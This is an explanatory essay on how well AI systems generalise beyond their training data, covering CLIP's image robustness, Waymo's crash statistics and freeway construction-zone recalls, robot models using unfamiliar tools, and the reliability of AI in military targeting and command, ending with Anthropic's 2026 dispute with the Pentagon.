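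Alec Radford and colleagues compared their model CLIP with ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet in the usual way. The two were equally accurate on ImageNet itself.

| Test images | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Art, cartoons and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |

CLIP was far above the line that had fitted earlier networks. Alex Fang and colleagues (2022) concluded that this advantage came mainly from the variety of the pictures it was trained on. Captions were another possible explanation, since words such as "banana" apply equally to photographs and drawings, but the advantage disappeared when they trained networks on ImageNet photographs with their original captions.

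CLIP may have done well because it had seen pictures much like those in the tests. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this by removing the training pictures most similar to the test images, and most of the advantage remained. In a later study, they trained the same kind of model on natural photographs alone, and it did much worse on drawings. Sketches are out-of-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet but fairly common in internet data, so CLIP's advantage in the table reflects a wider training distribution as well as better transfer.

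Radford and colleagues also fitted a classifier to CLIP's vectors using ImageNet's labelled photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted images fell slightly. The classifier had learned patterns that hold in ImageNet but not in pictures generally.

By 2022, Google's CoCa, trained on billions of images, had scored 86.3% on ImageNet and 82.7% on ObjectNet without fine-tuning on either. Naming the main object in a picture was largely no longer difficult, but identifying exactly what is in a picture and where still is. Misread images caused most of the errors in Humanity's First Exam.

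### Waymo's record on city streets

Driverless taxis offer a much larger test than any collection of photographs. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, publishes data on its crashes and mileage, so outsiders can calculate rates. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. According to Waymo, they had 0.67 crashes causing any injury per million miles, whoever was at fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or about 182 crashes instead of the roughly 1,023 expected at the human rate. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death.

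Waymo calculates the human figure from police records in the counties where it operates, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It then raises the number of injury crashes because an estimated 32% are never reported to the police. Without this last correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

An independent study came to a similar figure. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes an analysis by the institute of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police. The second figure varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

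Some of the difference may come from where and how fast the cars drive. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, reports that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Slow crashes injure fewer people. The human average is also easier to beat because it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Still, these effects would have to be very large to account for all of the reduction of about 80% that two analyses found.

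Much of driving consists of situations that recur with different cars, pedestrians and street corners. Waymo's record is good evidence that its system applies what it has learned to new instances of these situations. Both comparisons exclude freeways.

### Cones across a freeway

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, lists 13 occasions when the company's cars entered freeway construction zones. Six were in Phoenix in April 2026, when cars drove past signs saying a ramp was closed. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars passed between the cones marking off a closed lane.

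The meaning of traffic cones depends on their arrangement, which differs from one lane closure to the next. A row of cones across or along a lane means that the lane is closed, but a single cone means little, and cones stacked on a lorry don't signal a closure. A system that saw only separate obstacles could treat the space between two cones as a gap wide enough to drive through.

According to Waymo's filing, the cars failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" put the avoidance of other freeway hazards first, so they may not have missed this message every time. The distinction resembles the one that Lee and colleagues drew for language models, between failing to extract a relation and failing to apply it. Two other recalls point to the second kind of failure, which better perception alone would not have prevented. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), cars on faster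 roads detected a flooded lane and slowed down, but might not stop. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars stopped for a school bus with flashing lights, then set off again before the lights went out.

Waymo took its cars off freeways in May, updated the software of all 3,871 affected vehicles and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The update improved how the cars recognised construction zones, gave those zones more priority and made a car slow down if it might be in one. On 5 November, three Waymo cars still drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco.

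California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway rides in every other market the same day. The company said nobody had been hurt in the construction zones and the cars had hit nothing.

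The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. The recall for closed freeway lanes had no remedy yet. The regulator was also asking why most of the recorded school-bus violations had happened after Waymo said it had fixed that problem. These two problems look like examples of how a repair that works on the scenes engineers have studied may not carry over to a new version of the scene.

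### How a good average hides a bad scene

Waymo's 82% and California's ban are compatible because an average weights each kind of scene by how often it occurs. If a fraction p of all miles are of some rare kind, then

average crash rate = (1 − p) · rate on ordinary miles + p · rate on rare miles

When p is tiny, the last term stays small even if the rate on rare miles is very high. Suppose all 13 entries listed in the spring had ended in an injury. Waymo's total by the end of June would have risen from about 182 injury crashes to about 195, and its advantage over human drivers would have fallen only from 82% to 81%, even though the 13 added crashes would all have been among road workers. The bird network's errors on rare backgrounds likewise had little effect on its high overall score.

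Rare failures also come in clusters when every car runs the same software. Five of the April entries happened on one day, and all seven of the Bay Area entries happened on another. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may still read it correctly, but seven cars running the same system are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure. An average over millions of miles does not distinguish these from seven unrelated mistakes.

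None of this shows that people handle closures better than the cars do. People drive into construction zones too, and crash statistics leave out entries that don't end in a crash. But the regulator didn't need a comparison with human drivers to decide that the cars were putting workers at risk by repeatedly entering closures after a repair. It could restrict the cars on freeways and still allow them on city streets, where the evidence for them is strong.

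### What the crashes were like

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and former Navy fighter pilot, sorted self-driving car crashes in California in 2023 by cause. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI* (2026), she uses the results to argue for much stricter testing of AI in weapons.

| Cause | Share of crashes |
|---|---|
| Possible false detection: the car brakes hard for something that isn't there, and the car behind hits it | 50% |
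| Unexpected action by someone else | 33% |
| Missed detection, such as a pole or gate | 10% |
| Planning mistake: the car perceives the scene correctly but chooses a bad manoeuvre | 7% |

Designers had expected the two smaller categories, but according to Cummings, the larger ones emerged only once the cars were on public roads. This is a strong argument for real-world testing, because a simulator contains only the difficulties that somebody thought to include.

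Nobody knows what causes these false detections, and Cummings calls shadows and low sun only "possible" causes. She finds the 50% figure worrying because human drivers are struck from behind in only about 30% of their crashes, but a share can also rise because other crashes have become rarer. In Waymo's 2026 figures, about 48% of its injury crashes were between the front of one vehicle and the rear of another, compared with about 17% for human drivers. Yet its cars had only 88 such crashes where human drivers would have had 169. The share is high because injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell much further, from an expected 404 to 15. Rear-end crashes are still where Waymo has improved least on human drivers, which one would expect if its cars sometimes braked without a good reason, or if inattentive people kept driving into the back of them.

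The second category has more to do with analogy. Cummings's main example is a 2023 crash in San Francisco involving a Cruise robotaxi. A car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which braked but hit her. She ended up underneath, where the robotaxi had no sensors, and it dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over to the kerb. Its cameras had detected her and its accelerometers had registered an impact. A person would have put these facts together and stayed still.

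Cummings attributes this to computer vision having no memory. That is too strong a claim about all such systems, since engineers can give a system a record of what it has recently seen. It is harder to use that record to infer where someone must be now. One of Waymo's November recalls followed a similar lapse involving a person who was out of view but still part of the situation. A car was obeying a police officer's signals at an intersection when something briefly hid the officer, and a collision followed.

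Cummings also rejects any claim that AI drives better than people, because every company has remote staff who can advise or control its cars. This is a fair point about credit, since the crash rates are real but reflect the cars and the staff working together.

### Robots with unfamiliar tools

A robot has to find objects, as a self-driving car does, and then handle them. Until recently, robots were poor at applying a learned skill to a new situation. General-purpose robot models take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. *π0.7*, a 2026 paper by Ai, Amin and colleagues from the company Physical Intelligence, states that earlier models of this kind could not perform new tasks and often struggled even with instructions from their training.

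The model π0.7 has about 5 billion weights and was trained on a mixture of good and bad attempts by robots, videos of people and material from the internet. Without labels, such data would teach a model to average careful attempts with clumsy ones, so people scored each attempt for quality and marked the mistakes. The speed of each attempt was also included. When using the model, the operator asks for high quality. A second model can also generate an image of how the scene should look a few moments later, which shows details that words leave out, such as how to hold a fridge door.

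With this training, π0.7 folded a T-shirt on a type of robot for which it had no laundry training data. It did about as well as expert human operators controlling that robot for the first time. It also put a sweet potato into an air fryer, an unfamiliar appliance, while a person coached it step by step in words. The researchers then used the coaching to train part of the system to give such instructions itself. The coaching gave more help than the hint about the fortress story, because it supplied the steps as well as the connection. The air fryer result is therefore good evidence that the model can recombine familiar movements, but weaker evidence that it could have worked out how to use the appliance alone.

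In August 2026 another company, Generalist AI, reported that a robot had used a banana as a brush. The company's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes two ways of teaching its model a task. In the faster way, called in-context learning, a person puts one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds into the model's 30-second memory, and the robot tries the task at once. The robot used the banana after being taught the slower way, which adjusts the model's weights in ten small steps on five minutes of demonstrations, or about 50 examples.

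| Method | Average success on ten tasks |
|---|---|
| One demonstration, no change to the weights | 59% |
| Five minutes of demonstrations, ten adjustments | 83% |

The tasks were short, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. Generalist AI says it had not trained the model to learn from demonstrations in its memory. A recording from a simulator also worked as a demonstration, though the model had never trained on simulated scenes. After two separate demonstrations, one of unzipping a pouch and one of taking money from it, the robot did both in sequence and supplied the movements in between.

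People spent five minutes showing Generalist AI's model how to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush. When the robot was given a banana instead, it used that to sweep the block in. In Gentner's terms, the banana takes the brush's place in the relation "pushes the block into the bowl", and the bristles and handle are not part of the analogy. Generalist AI gives no success rate, so we know that the robot can do this but not how often it succeeds.

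The robot may also have learned to make a sweeping motion with whatever was in its gripper, in which case it could succeed with a banana without detecting that the tool had changed. The dustpan is better evidence because the robot used it to lift the block and tip it into the bowl, achieving the same result with a different action. Repeating the demonstrated motion would not do that. Generalist AI searched descriptions of 1.9 million training scenes and found nothing similar, though the search could have missed anything the descriptions left out.

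The ten adjustments changed the weights by less than 0.15%, so most of what the robot needed must already have been in the model. The company compares the process to reminding the model of something it nearly knows. It also found that the robot improvised more after fewer adjustments, presumably because the model stayed closer to its broad earlier training. Similarly, fitting CLIP further to ImageNet raised its accuracy there and slightly lowered it elsewhere. Generalist AI's previous model could reach 99% on a task after much longer training on it. If the pattern holds, developers who want that reliability on one task may have to give up some of the flexibility that let a robot sweep with a banana.

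## Why the battlefield is a hard place to generalise

In war, the enemy has good reason to arrange a scene so that a machine misreads it, a problem driverless cars rarely face. Jurriaan van Diggelen, who leads research on human-machine teams at the Dutch research organisation TNO, told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee in May 2023 that a machine-learning model can predict only from patterns in its training data, and that an enemy will try to behave in ways those data don't cover.

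His claim about patterns is too strong if a pattern means a kind of scene, because language models have continued sequences of nonsense words and proved theorems that were not in their training data. If patterns include relations such as "same as the first item", the claim is true but does not establish how far those relations generalise. His point about the enemy holds on either reading, because a system that has learned sound general relations must still apply them to scenes the enemy has designed to mislead it.

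### Few recordings of combat

Laura Nolan, a software engineer who left Google over its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that few large military datasets exist. Armed forces keep the ones they have private. She said engineers would need recordings of combat to build weapons, and these are hard to collect because combat is rare.

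Existing recordings also cover some viewpoints far better than others. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* explains that a military may have many images from satellites and drones but very few from viewpoints that were of no use in the fighting. A car company can film pedestrians and street lights from every side, but filming Chinese or Russian missiles that way is much harder.

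The article, published in December 2021, describes a US Air Force test that shows the effect. An experimental program did well at finding a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the scene at an angle. The testers then had it look for several missiles in data from a different sensor, which viewed the scene from almost directly above. According to Major General Daniel Simpson, the program was right about 25% of the time in this second test, although its confidence in its answers was 90%.

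The 90% was a score the program calculated, not a measured accuracy. If such scores are trustworthy, about 90 of every 100 answers scored at 90% should be right, but here about 25 were. The score comes from the same training as the answers, so it can be just as wrong on an unfamiliar view. This is worse than low accuracy alone, because an operator may use the score to decide which answers to check.

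Simpson called the change a subtle tweak, but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so we can't tell from the result which of them made the system perform worse. He also didn't say how many images there were. He blamed the training data but still wanted the Air Force to pursue the technology. More varied pictures would probably have helped, as they did for CLIP. When real pictures are missing, engineers increasingly generate artificial ones from the data they have, but a generated view of a missile from above can only be as accurate as the engineers' knowledge of how it looks from that angle.

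Since Nolan spoke, the war in Ukraine has made drone video of combat plentiful. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had collected 2 million hours (228 years) of it since 2022. Software can learn from this footage what tanks, trenches and artillery look like from a drone, but the footage comes from one theatre of war and mostly from one kind of viewpoint.

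*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes how a targeting system could mislead even careful engineers. Suppose they train it on many landscapes but check and adjust it only in temperate Europe. They keep each adjustment that helps there, without seeing its effect elsewhere. The system may then do badly in the tropics even though its training included them. This is a prediction, not a test result, but it resembles what happened when CLIP was fitted further to ImageNet and its accuracy on other pictures fell slightly.

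### An enemy who looks for the mistakes

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military technology, gives an example in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Engineers working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days improving a robot's ability to detect people by having Marines walk around in front of it. On the seventh day they put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected, and all eight did. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked along holding up fir branches to look like a tree.

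The detector had apparently learned what walking people look like, and a somersaulting Marine has few of the same features. A human guard would have wondered why a box was moving. The story is a DARPA official's recollection of one detector on one day, so it isn't enough to estimate a failure rate. But it does show that the Marines could beat the system without knowing anything about its software, by moving in ways nobody had thought to include in its training data.

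Ordinary accuracy figures can't allow for this. Suppose a detector finds 95% of tanks and misses the other 5% because they are under a certain kind of net. Once the enemy discovers this and covers every tank, the detector finds none of them, although its weights are exactly the same as before. The 95% was true only for a particular mix of tanks, and the enemy controls the mix. The relevant figure is therefore

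worst-case error = the largest error of h on any distribution Q in U

where h is the rule the network has learned and U is the set of situations the enemy can afford to create. Sagawa and colleagues did something similar when they trained a network to do well on the worst of four combinations of bird and background. They could list the four combinations in advance. A military engineer would have to list somersaults.

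Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that war is often a search for novelty and surprise, so it would be strange if planners could say beforehand what data they would need.

An opponent can also search for weaknesses systematically. In 2017 researchers at MIT printed a plastic turtle with a surface pattern that made an image classifier label it a rifle from almost any angle. Even a system with high average skill can have weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human champion. He had learned to exploit a weakness that another program found by playing over a million games against KataGo, and he played without a computer's help.

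The defenders can adapt too. Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI at the University of Southampton, told the Lords that Ukrainian personnel had built and deployed many drone and machine-learning systems within two weeks, with some success. The outcome depends on which side adapts faster. If the enemy adopts a new disguise every 30 days and retraining takes 14, the system will be out of date almost half the time. Letting weapons learn directly from whatever they encounter would shorten the delay, but van Diggelen advised against it because the enemy could then manipulate what they learn.

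Keith Dear, a former military intelligence officer then at the technology company Fujitsu, pointed out that camouflage and misinformation also work on people. People have mistaken inflatable tanks for real ones, for example. But one guard may check a box that fooled another, whereas every copy of a network will have the same blind spot and can repeat the mistake, as when several Waymo cars entered the same closed lane.

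### Broken sensors and lost links

Some unfamiliar inputs come from damage rather than deception. Muffy Calder told the Lords that sensors can degrade, fail or "downright lie", and that when an event is rare, it is hard to tell a fault from something unusual. If a sensor gives a false unusual reading once in 1,000 readings, and a real unusual event occurs once in 10,000, about ten of every eleven unusual readings are faults. A system that learns to ignore unusual readings will be right nearly every time but will miss a surprise attack.

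The enemy causes many of these failures on purpose. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the rewrite of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, described the problem in Ukraine to Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A pilot steers an explosive drone by watching its video feed, and Russian jamming cuts the connection. Some Ukrainian drones now have software that can keep them on target for roughly the last kilometre without the pilot.

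Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that this terminal guidance had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At those rates, a unit needs on average fewer than two drones per hit, down from between five and ten. The figures are rough estimates, not results from a controlled trial. Much of the gain must come from the drone no longer needing its link to the pilot, who can't steer without seeing the picture.

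Terminal guidance requires little generalisation. The pilot has already chosen the vehicle, and the software has to recognise the same vehicle a few seconds later, from nearly the same direction, as it grows larger on the screen. Horowitz also describes weapons that fly to an area and compare what they see with a library of permitted targets until something matches. These weapons have to recognise a new vehicle in a new place, possibly under a net, so high hit rates for terminal guidance are weak evidence of how well they work.

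Evidence about such weapons is scarce. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that Russia's Lancet drone, which crashes into its target, reportedly has autonomous targeting and has been widely used in Ukraine. But Cummings notes that militaries are not open about how their AI performs, so she turned to self-driving cars for evidence.

### What a camera can't show about a person

Many of the categories that matter in war depend on what a person is doing at the time, whereas a tank is a tank from any angle, even if a network fails to recognise it. Under the laws of war, a soldier who clearly shows an intention to surrender is no longer a lawful target, and a civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting. The same man with the same rifle may be a farmer guarding animals in the morning and a fighter in the afternoon.

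In Gentner's terms, "wears green" and "carries a rifle" are attributes of one person, whereas "is fighting against" and "is surrendering to" are relations between people. Appearance is a clue to these relations, and it may predict them so well in training that a system learns to use it as a shortcut. Ramchurn described a system that mistakes a child with a toy gun for a terrorist. He was describing the effect of corrupted training data, but uncorrupted data could produce the same error if nearly everyone holding a gun-shaped object in the examples was a fighter.

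Buildings can change category too. Dear described an enemy that puts anti-aircraft weapons on hospital roofs. Following a rule never to target hospitals would leave the weapons protected, but following a rule always to target anti-aircraft weapons would mean destroying the hospitals. A commander has to ask what the weapon is doing there, who is inside, and whether the expected harm to them would be excessive compared with the military advantage, a test lawyers call proportionality.

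Nolan told the Lords that a weapon could not apply that test, because it would need information about the attack's value to the wider campaign, which images of the ground don't contain. Her argument is strong for a drone that has only a camera, but weaker for a system that also receives orders, maps and reports in words, which language models can use. Such a system would still depend on a working link and up-to-date information. Taniel Yusef, a visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, noted that a distant negotiation can change the context of an attack in a split second.

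Nolan also retold a story from Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, about software that failed because it lacked context, even though it used no machine learning. A navy pilot on an exercise selected a dummy missile and fired. The aircraft's software detected that something was blocking that launch tube and switched to another, which held a live missile. The switch would have been helpful in combat, but everything the software could sense was the same in combat and in the exercise, and it had no way to represent the difference.

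Training needs right answers as well as examples, and people may not agree on the right answers about battlefield decisions. Yusef pointed out that lawyers can reach different conclusions about whether the same attack was proportionate. A network that learns from their judgements will learn some mixture of their views. Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations at Southampton, argued that only a human can make such judgements. His claim is about responsibility, so measuring a system's accuracy could not settle it.

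### Rare targets and false alarms

Even when everyone agrees on the right answer, a system that is usually right can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a drone surveys 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are hostile, and its classifier identifies each kind correctly 95% of the time. It flags 95 of the hostile vehicles and 5% of the 9,900 harmless ones, or 495. Only 95 of its 590 alarms are true, about 16%.

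In general, if p is the share of vehicles that are hostile, d the share of hostile vehicles the classifier detects and r the share of harmless ones it correctly ignores, then

share of alarms that are true = p · d ÷ [p · d + (1 − p) · (1 − r)]

Suppose the system moves to a new region, where detection falls to 70% and correct rejection to 80%. It finds 70 hostile vehicles but also flags 1,980 harmless ones, so about 3% of its alarms are correct. The table shows the two effects separately and adds a case in which half the vehicles are hostile.

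| Vehicles that are hostile | Hostile ones detected | Harmless ones ignored | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 95% | 16% |
| 1 in 100 | 70% | 95% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 80% | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 70% | 80% | 3% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 in 2 | 70% | 80% | 78% |

The alarms are unreliable mainly because there are so many harmless vehicles to misclassify. If one vehicle in 100 is hostile, 95% of the alarms will be true only if the classifier wrongly flags no more than about one harmless vehicle in 2,000. An engineer would need many thousands of pictures of harmless vehicles to confirm a rate that low, and the result would hold only for vehicles and places like those in the pictures.

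Overall accuracy can be misleading when few vehicles are hostile. If only 1% are, a classifier that never raised an alarm would be right about 99% of the vehicles and find none of the targets. The share of hostile vehicles is also part of the distribution, and it can change even if nothing else does. A classifier whose alarms were 95% correct in a test with equal numbers of tanks and lorries would be right in only 16% of its alarms over a busy road where 1% of vehicles are hostile.

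Checking each alarm with a second classifier of the same quality helps if the two make independent mistakes. Before the move, this check would raise the share of true alarms from 16% to about 78%. After the move, it would raise the share from 3% to only 11%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because classifiers with similar training are likely to misclassify the same shadows and farm machines.

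These rates are invented to show the arithmetic, and an alarm isn't yet an attack. But they show why the reliability of an alarm depends so much on where a commander sends the weapon. If the commander already knows from other intelligence that half the vehicles in a valley are hostile, even the weakened classifier is right in 78% of its alarms. Over a city, where few vehicles are hostile, most of its alarms would be for civilians.

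### Whether command needs a kind of reasoning that machines lack

A commander has to work out what the enemy is doing as well as where its vehicles are. Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We’ll never have a model of an AI major-general*, argue that machine learning can't do this because it relies on induction, while war demands abduction. They say no amount of data or computing power can turn induction into abduction.

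Suppose lorries have carried fuel up a road on each of the last 20 nights. An analyst who expects them again tonight is reasoning by induction. If they don't come, the analyst may look for the best explanation for their absence, which is called abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Perhaps the enemy is withdrawing, or has sent the fuel elsewhere for an attack.

Part of this is ordinary calculation. By a rule that goes back to the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, the probability of an explanation after seeing the evidence is proportional to

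its probability beforehand × the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true

| Explanation | Beforehand | Chance of no lorries | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual, only a delay | 90% | 5% | 41% |
| The enemy is withdrawing | 6% | 50% | 27% |
| The enemy is preparing an attack elsewhere | 4% | 90% | 32% |

With the lorries missing, an attack is eight times as likely as before. A simple program could calculate this, but someone first has to list the possible explanations. If the enemy has stopped the lorries because it knows that the analyst is watching, no calculation with these three rows will show that. The hard part of abduction is thinking of the explanation, much as the hard part for Gick and Holyoak's students was thinking of the fortress story.

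Hunter and Bowen are right that training is a form of induction, since it fits weights to examples, but that doesn't mean the trained network can only extend past trends. Networks trained on sums learned to add by rotating angles, a procedure nobody had given them. The agents that solved the ARC-AGI-3 games used inference to the best explanation. They proposed rules to explain what they had seen, tested them against earlier moves and replaced those that failed.

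Squishy Computer's *LLMs for theory-building*, an essay in a technology newsletter, suggests that generating many guesses and checking them can imitate abduction, and links this to mathematics and programming, where guesses are easy to check. A commander can't launch 1,000 attacks and keep the one that worked, and the enemy may have planted the evidence. Hunter and Bowen's case against machine commanders therefore works better as an argument about the lack of checks than about types of logic. That argument would weaken if someone built a way to test explanations under realistic enough wartime conditions.

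Hunter and Bowen also raise undecidability, the mathematical result that for some classes of question no procedure can always give the right answer. One of their sources shows that this applies even to the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. But people play that game well without a perfect procedure, and nobody has shown that a human general can decide what a computer can't. Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*, which agrees with Hunter and Bowen, quotes their more practical point that command requires several kinds of inference and the judgement to know when to use each.

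Trials of AI in planning have given mixed results so far. In a US Air Force exercise in 2025, people and AI tools planned how to strike a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, the staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI produced ten in about eight seconds, but not all of the AI's plans would have worked. The 400-fold difference in speed per plan overstates the advantage because the plans still have to be checked. If an officer needs five minutes to check each one, all ten take 50 minutes.

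In experiments at the US Army War College, language models were unreliable at calculation, geography and long-term memory, according to Military Strategy Magazine. Tools can fix some of these problems. Running code helped GPT-4 with letter puzzles, and keeping its earlier reasoning helped GPT-6 Astra with unfamiliar games, but neither remedy gives a model an explanation it lacks, such as why the lorries stopped.

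### Measuring machines against soldiers

Dear told the Lords that machines should be compared with people, not with perfection. He proposed measuring how often soldiers make mistakes in different scenarios, especially under pressure, and then testing machines in the same ones. If the machines wrongly attacked fewer people and missed fewer real threats, he thought it would be unethical not to use them, and a grieving parent might one day sue the Ministry of Defence for leaving a decision to a person rather than a machine.

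People do make terrible mistakes under pressure. In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computer system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Navy investigators attributed the false reports to stress and the expectation of an attack. The mistake was also a failed analogy, because the crew had matched the airliner with an attacking fighter and reported the dive that a fighter would have made.

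Dear's test is sound where it can be carried out, and a similar comparison gives the best evidence for Waymo's cars. But the test requires the machine to be better on both kinds of error. Suppose soldiers wrongly flag 2% of harmless vehicles and miss 20% of hostile ones, while a machine wrongly flags 3% and misses 5%. Among the 10,000 vehicles in the earlier example, the machine would catch 15 more hostile vehicles and flag 99 more harmless ones. Error rates alone don't show whether that is an improvement.

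The scenarios are the greater difficulty. Dear suggested starting in a simulator, but its designers choose every situation, so the results may not hold against an enemy who acts differently. In 2020 a program beat an F-16 pilot in a series of simulated dogfights. Hunter and Bowen cite the scholars Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, who doubted what this proved because a simpler threat could fool a program that had become used to complex ones. A fair test would therefore include opponents who have time to study both the soldiers and the machine.

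What the public accepts may not depend on fairness. James Black of the research organisation RAND Europe told the Lords that how good a driverless car must be is a political and cultural choice, and that the same applies to weapons. Payne expected people to hold machines to a higher standard than soldiers, but he expected fear of falling behind an enemy to lower that standard.

### The case for narrow tasks

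Horowitz says about 40 militaries have used autonomous weapons since the 1980s. The best known is Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on ships. When more missiles are approaching than a crew could handle, an operator can switch on a mode that lets the gun find and shoot at them by itself. Most such weapons follow rules written by engineers rather than learning from examples.

Black contrasted a ship defending itself against a missile with a weapon that has to judge people's faces in a crowded city. The ship's task is easier partly because the scene contains less, and partly because the missile is harder for an enemy to disguise. A small object flying very fast towards the ship is dangerous because of that relation to the ship, and a missile that stopped flying towards it would no longer be a threat. An enemy can repaint a tank, however, without making it any less dangerous.

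A shared relation can still mislead. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile and shot it down, killing its two crew members. An aircraft heading home can follow a similar path to a missile heading for the battery. The system for identifying friendly aircraft had failed, and the battery's operators had little time to question the classification.

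Machine learning widens the range of narrow tasks a weapon can perform. Horowitz gives the example of a drone that a trained person launches into a particular area, carrying a classifier trained on an excellent set of images of one kind of target, such as Russian tanks. He thinks ethical objections to such a weapon would not be persuasive if it hit its target more reliably than "the 18-year-old on their fifth cigarette" and a human remained accountable. Van Diggelen similarly advised the Lords to pick out well-defined contexts, test systems in them and use those systems nowhere else.

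Both proposals make the battlefield more like the training data, so the system doesn't have to handle every possible situation. The commander's choice of area also raises the share of vehicles that are hostile, which makes the alarms more reliable, as in the last rows of the table. But someone has to notice when conditions no longer match those in the tests. For example, a valley full of tanks on Monday may be full of refugees on Wednesday. Older radar-seeking missiles can't be recalled after launch, and Horowitz says the radar they find might be on top of a school.

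### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, fought publicly over the reliability of AI weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, dated 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that Claude already helped the military with intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations (Amodei, 2026). He refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, by which he meant weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved.

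He objected to such weapons because today's most advanced models "are simply not reliable enough". He did not oppose them in principle, and he called the partly autonomous ones in Ukraine vital and thought that fully autonomous ones might become so. The Pentagon wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use, and he said it had turned down an offer to work together on improving the models.

Amodei's statement contains no test results, but other evidence supports his view of current models. Even the best models sometimes got the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam wrong, and misread images were the main cause of errors. Cummings reached the same conclusion about weapons in February 2026. Some of her reasons no longer hold, such as her claim that generative AI can't reliably do mathematics, and her 53% figure for spatial reasoning comes from tests of much older models. Her concern about how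 AI judges uncertain physical situations is harder to dismiss.

Horowitz agreed with Anthropic that language models weren't ready to control weapons, but he thought the argument was mostly beside the point because, as far as he knew, the Pentagon had not been trying to build such weapons. A model like Claude runs in a data centre, and an autonomous weapon has to keep working after it loses its connection. Even if engineers could fit a model into a weapon, he doubted that it would pass the Pentagon's own review. He worried more about senior officials who trust an AI system's advice too much. That concern applies to current practice, since The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a March report that the military was using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran.

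The Pentagon argued that private companies should not be able to constrain military action, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). It did not defend the models' reliability. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies that could expose military systems to sabotage, and Anthropic sued in March. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the decision was illegal and had punished the company for its criticism.

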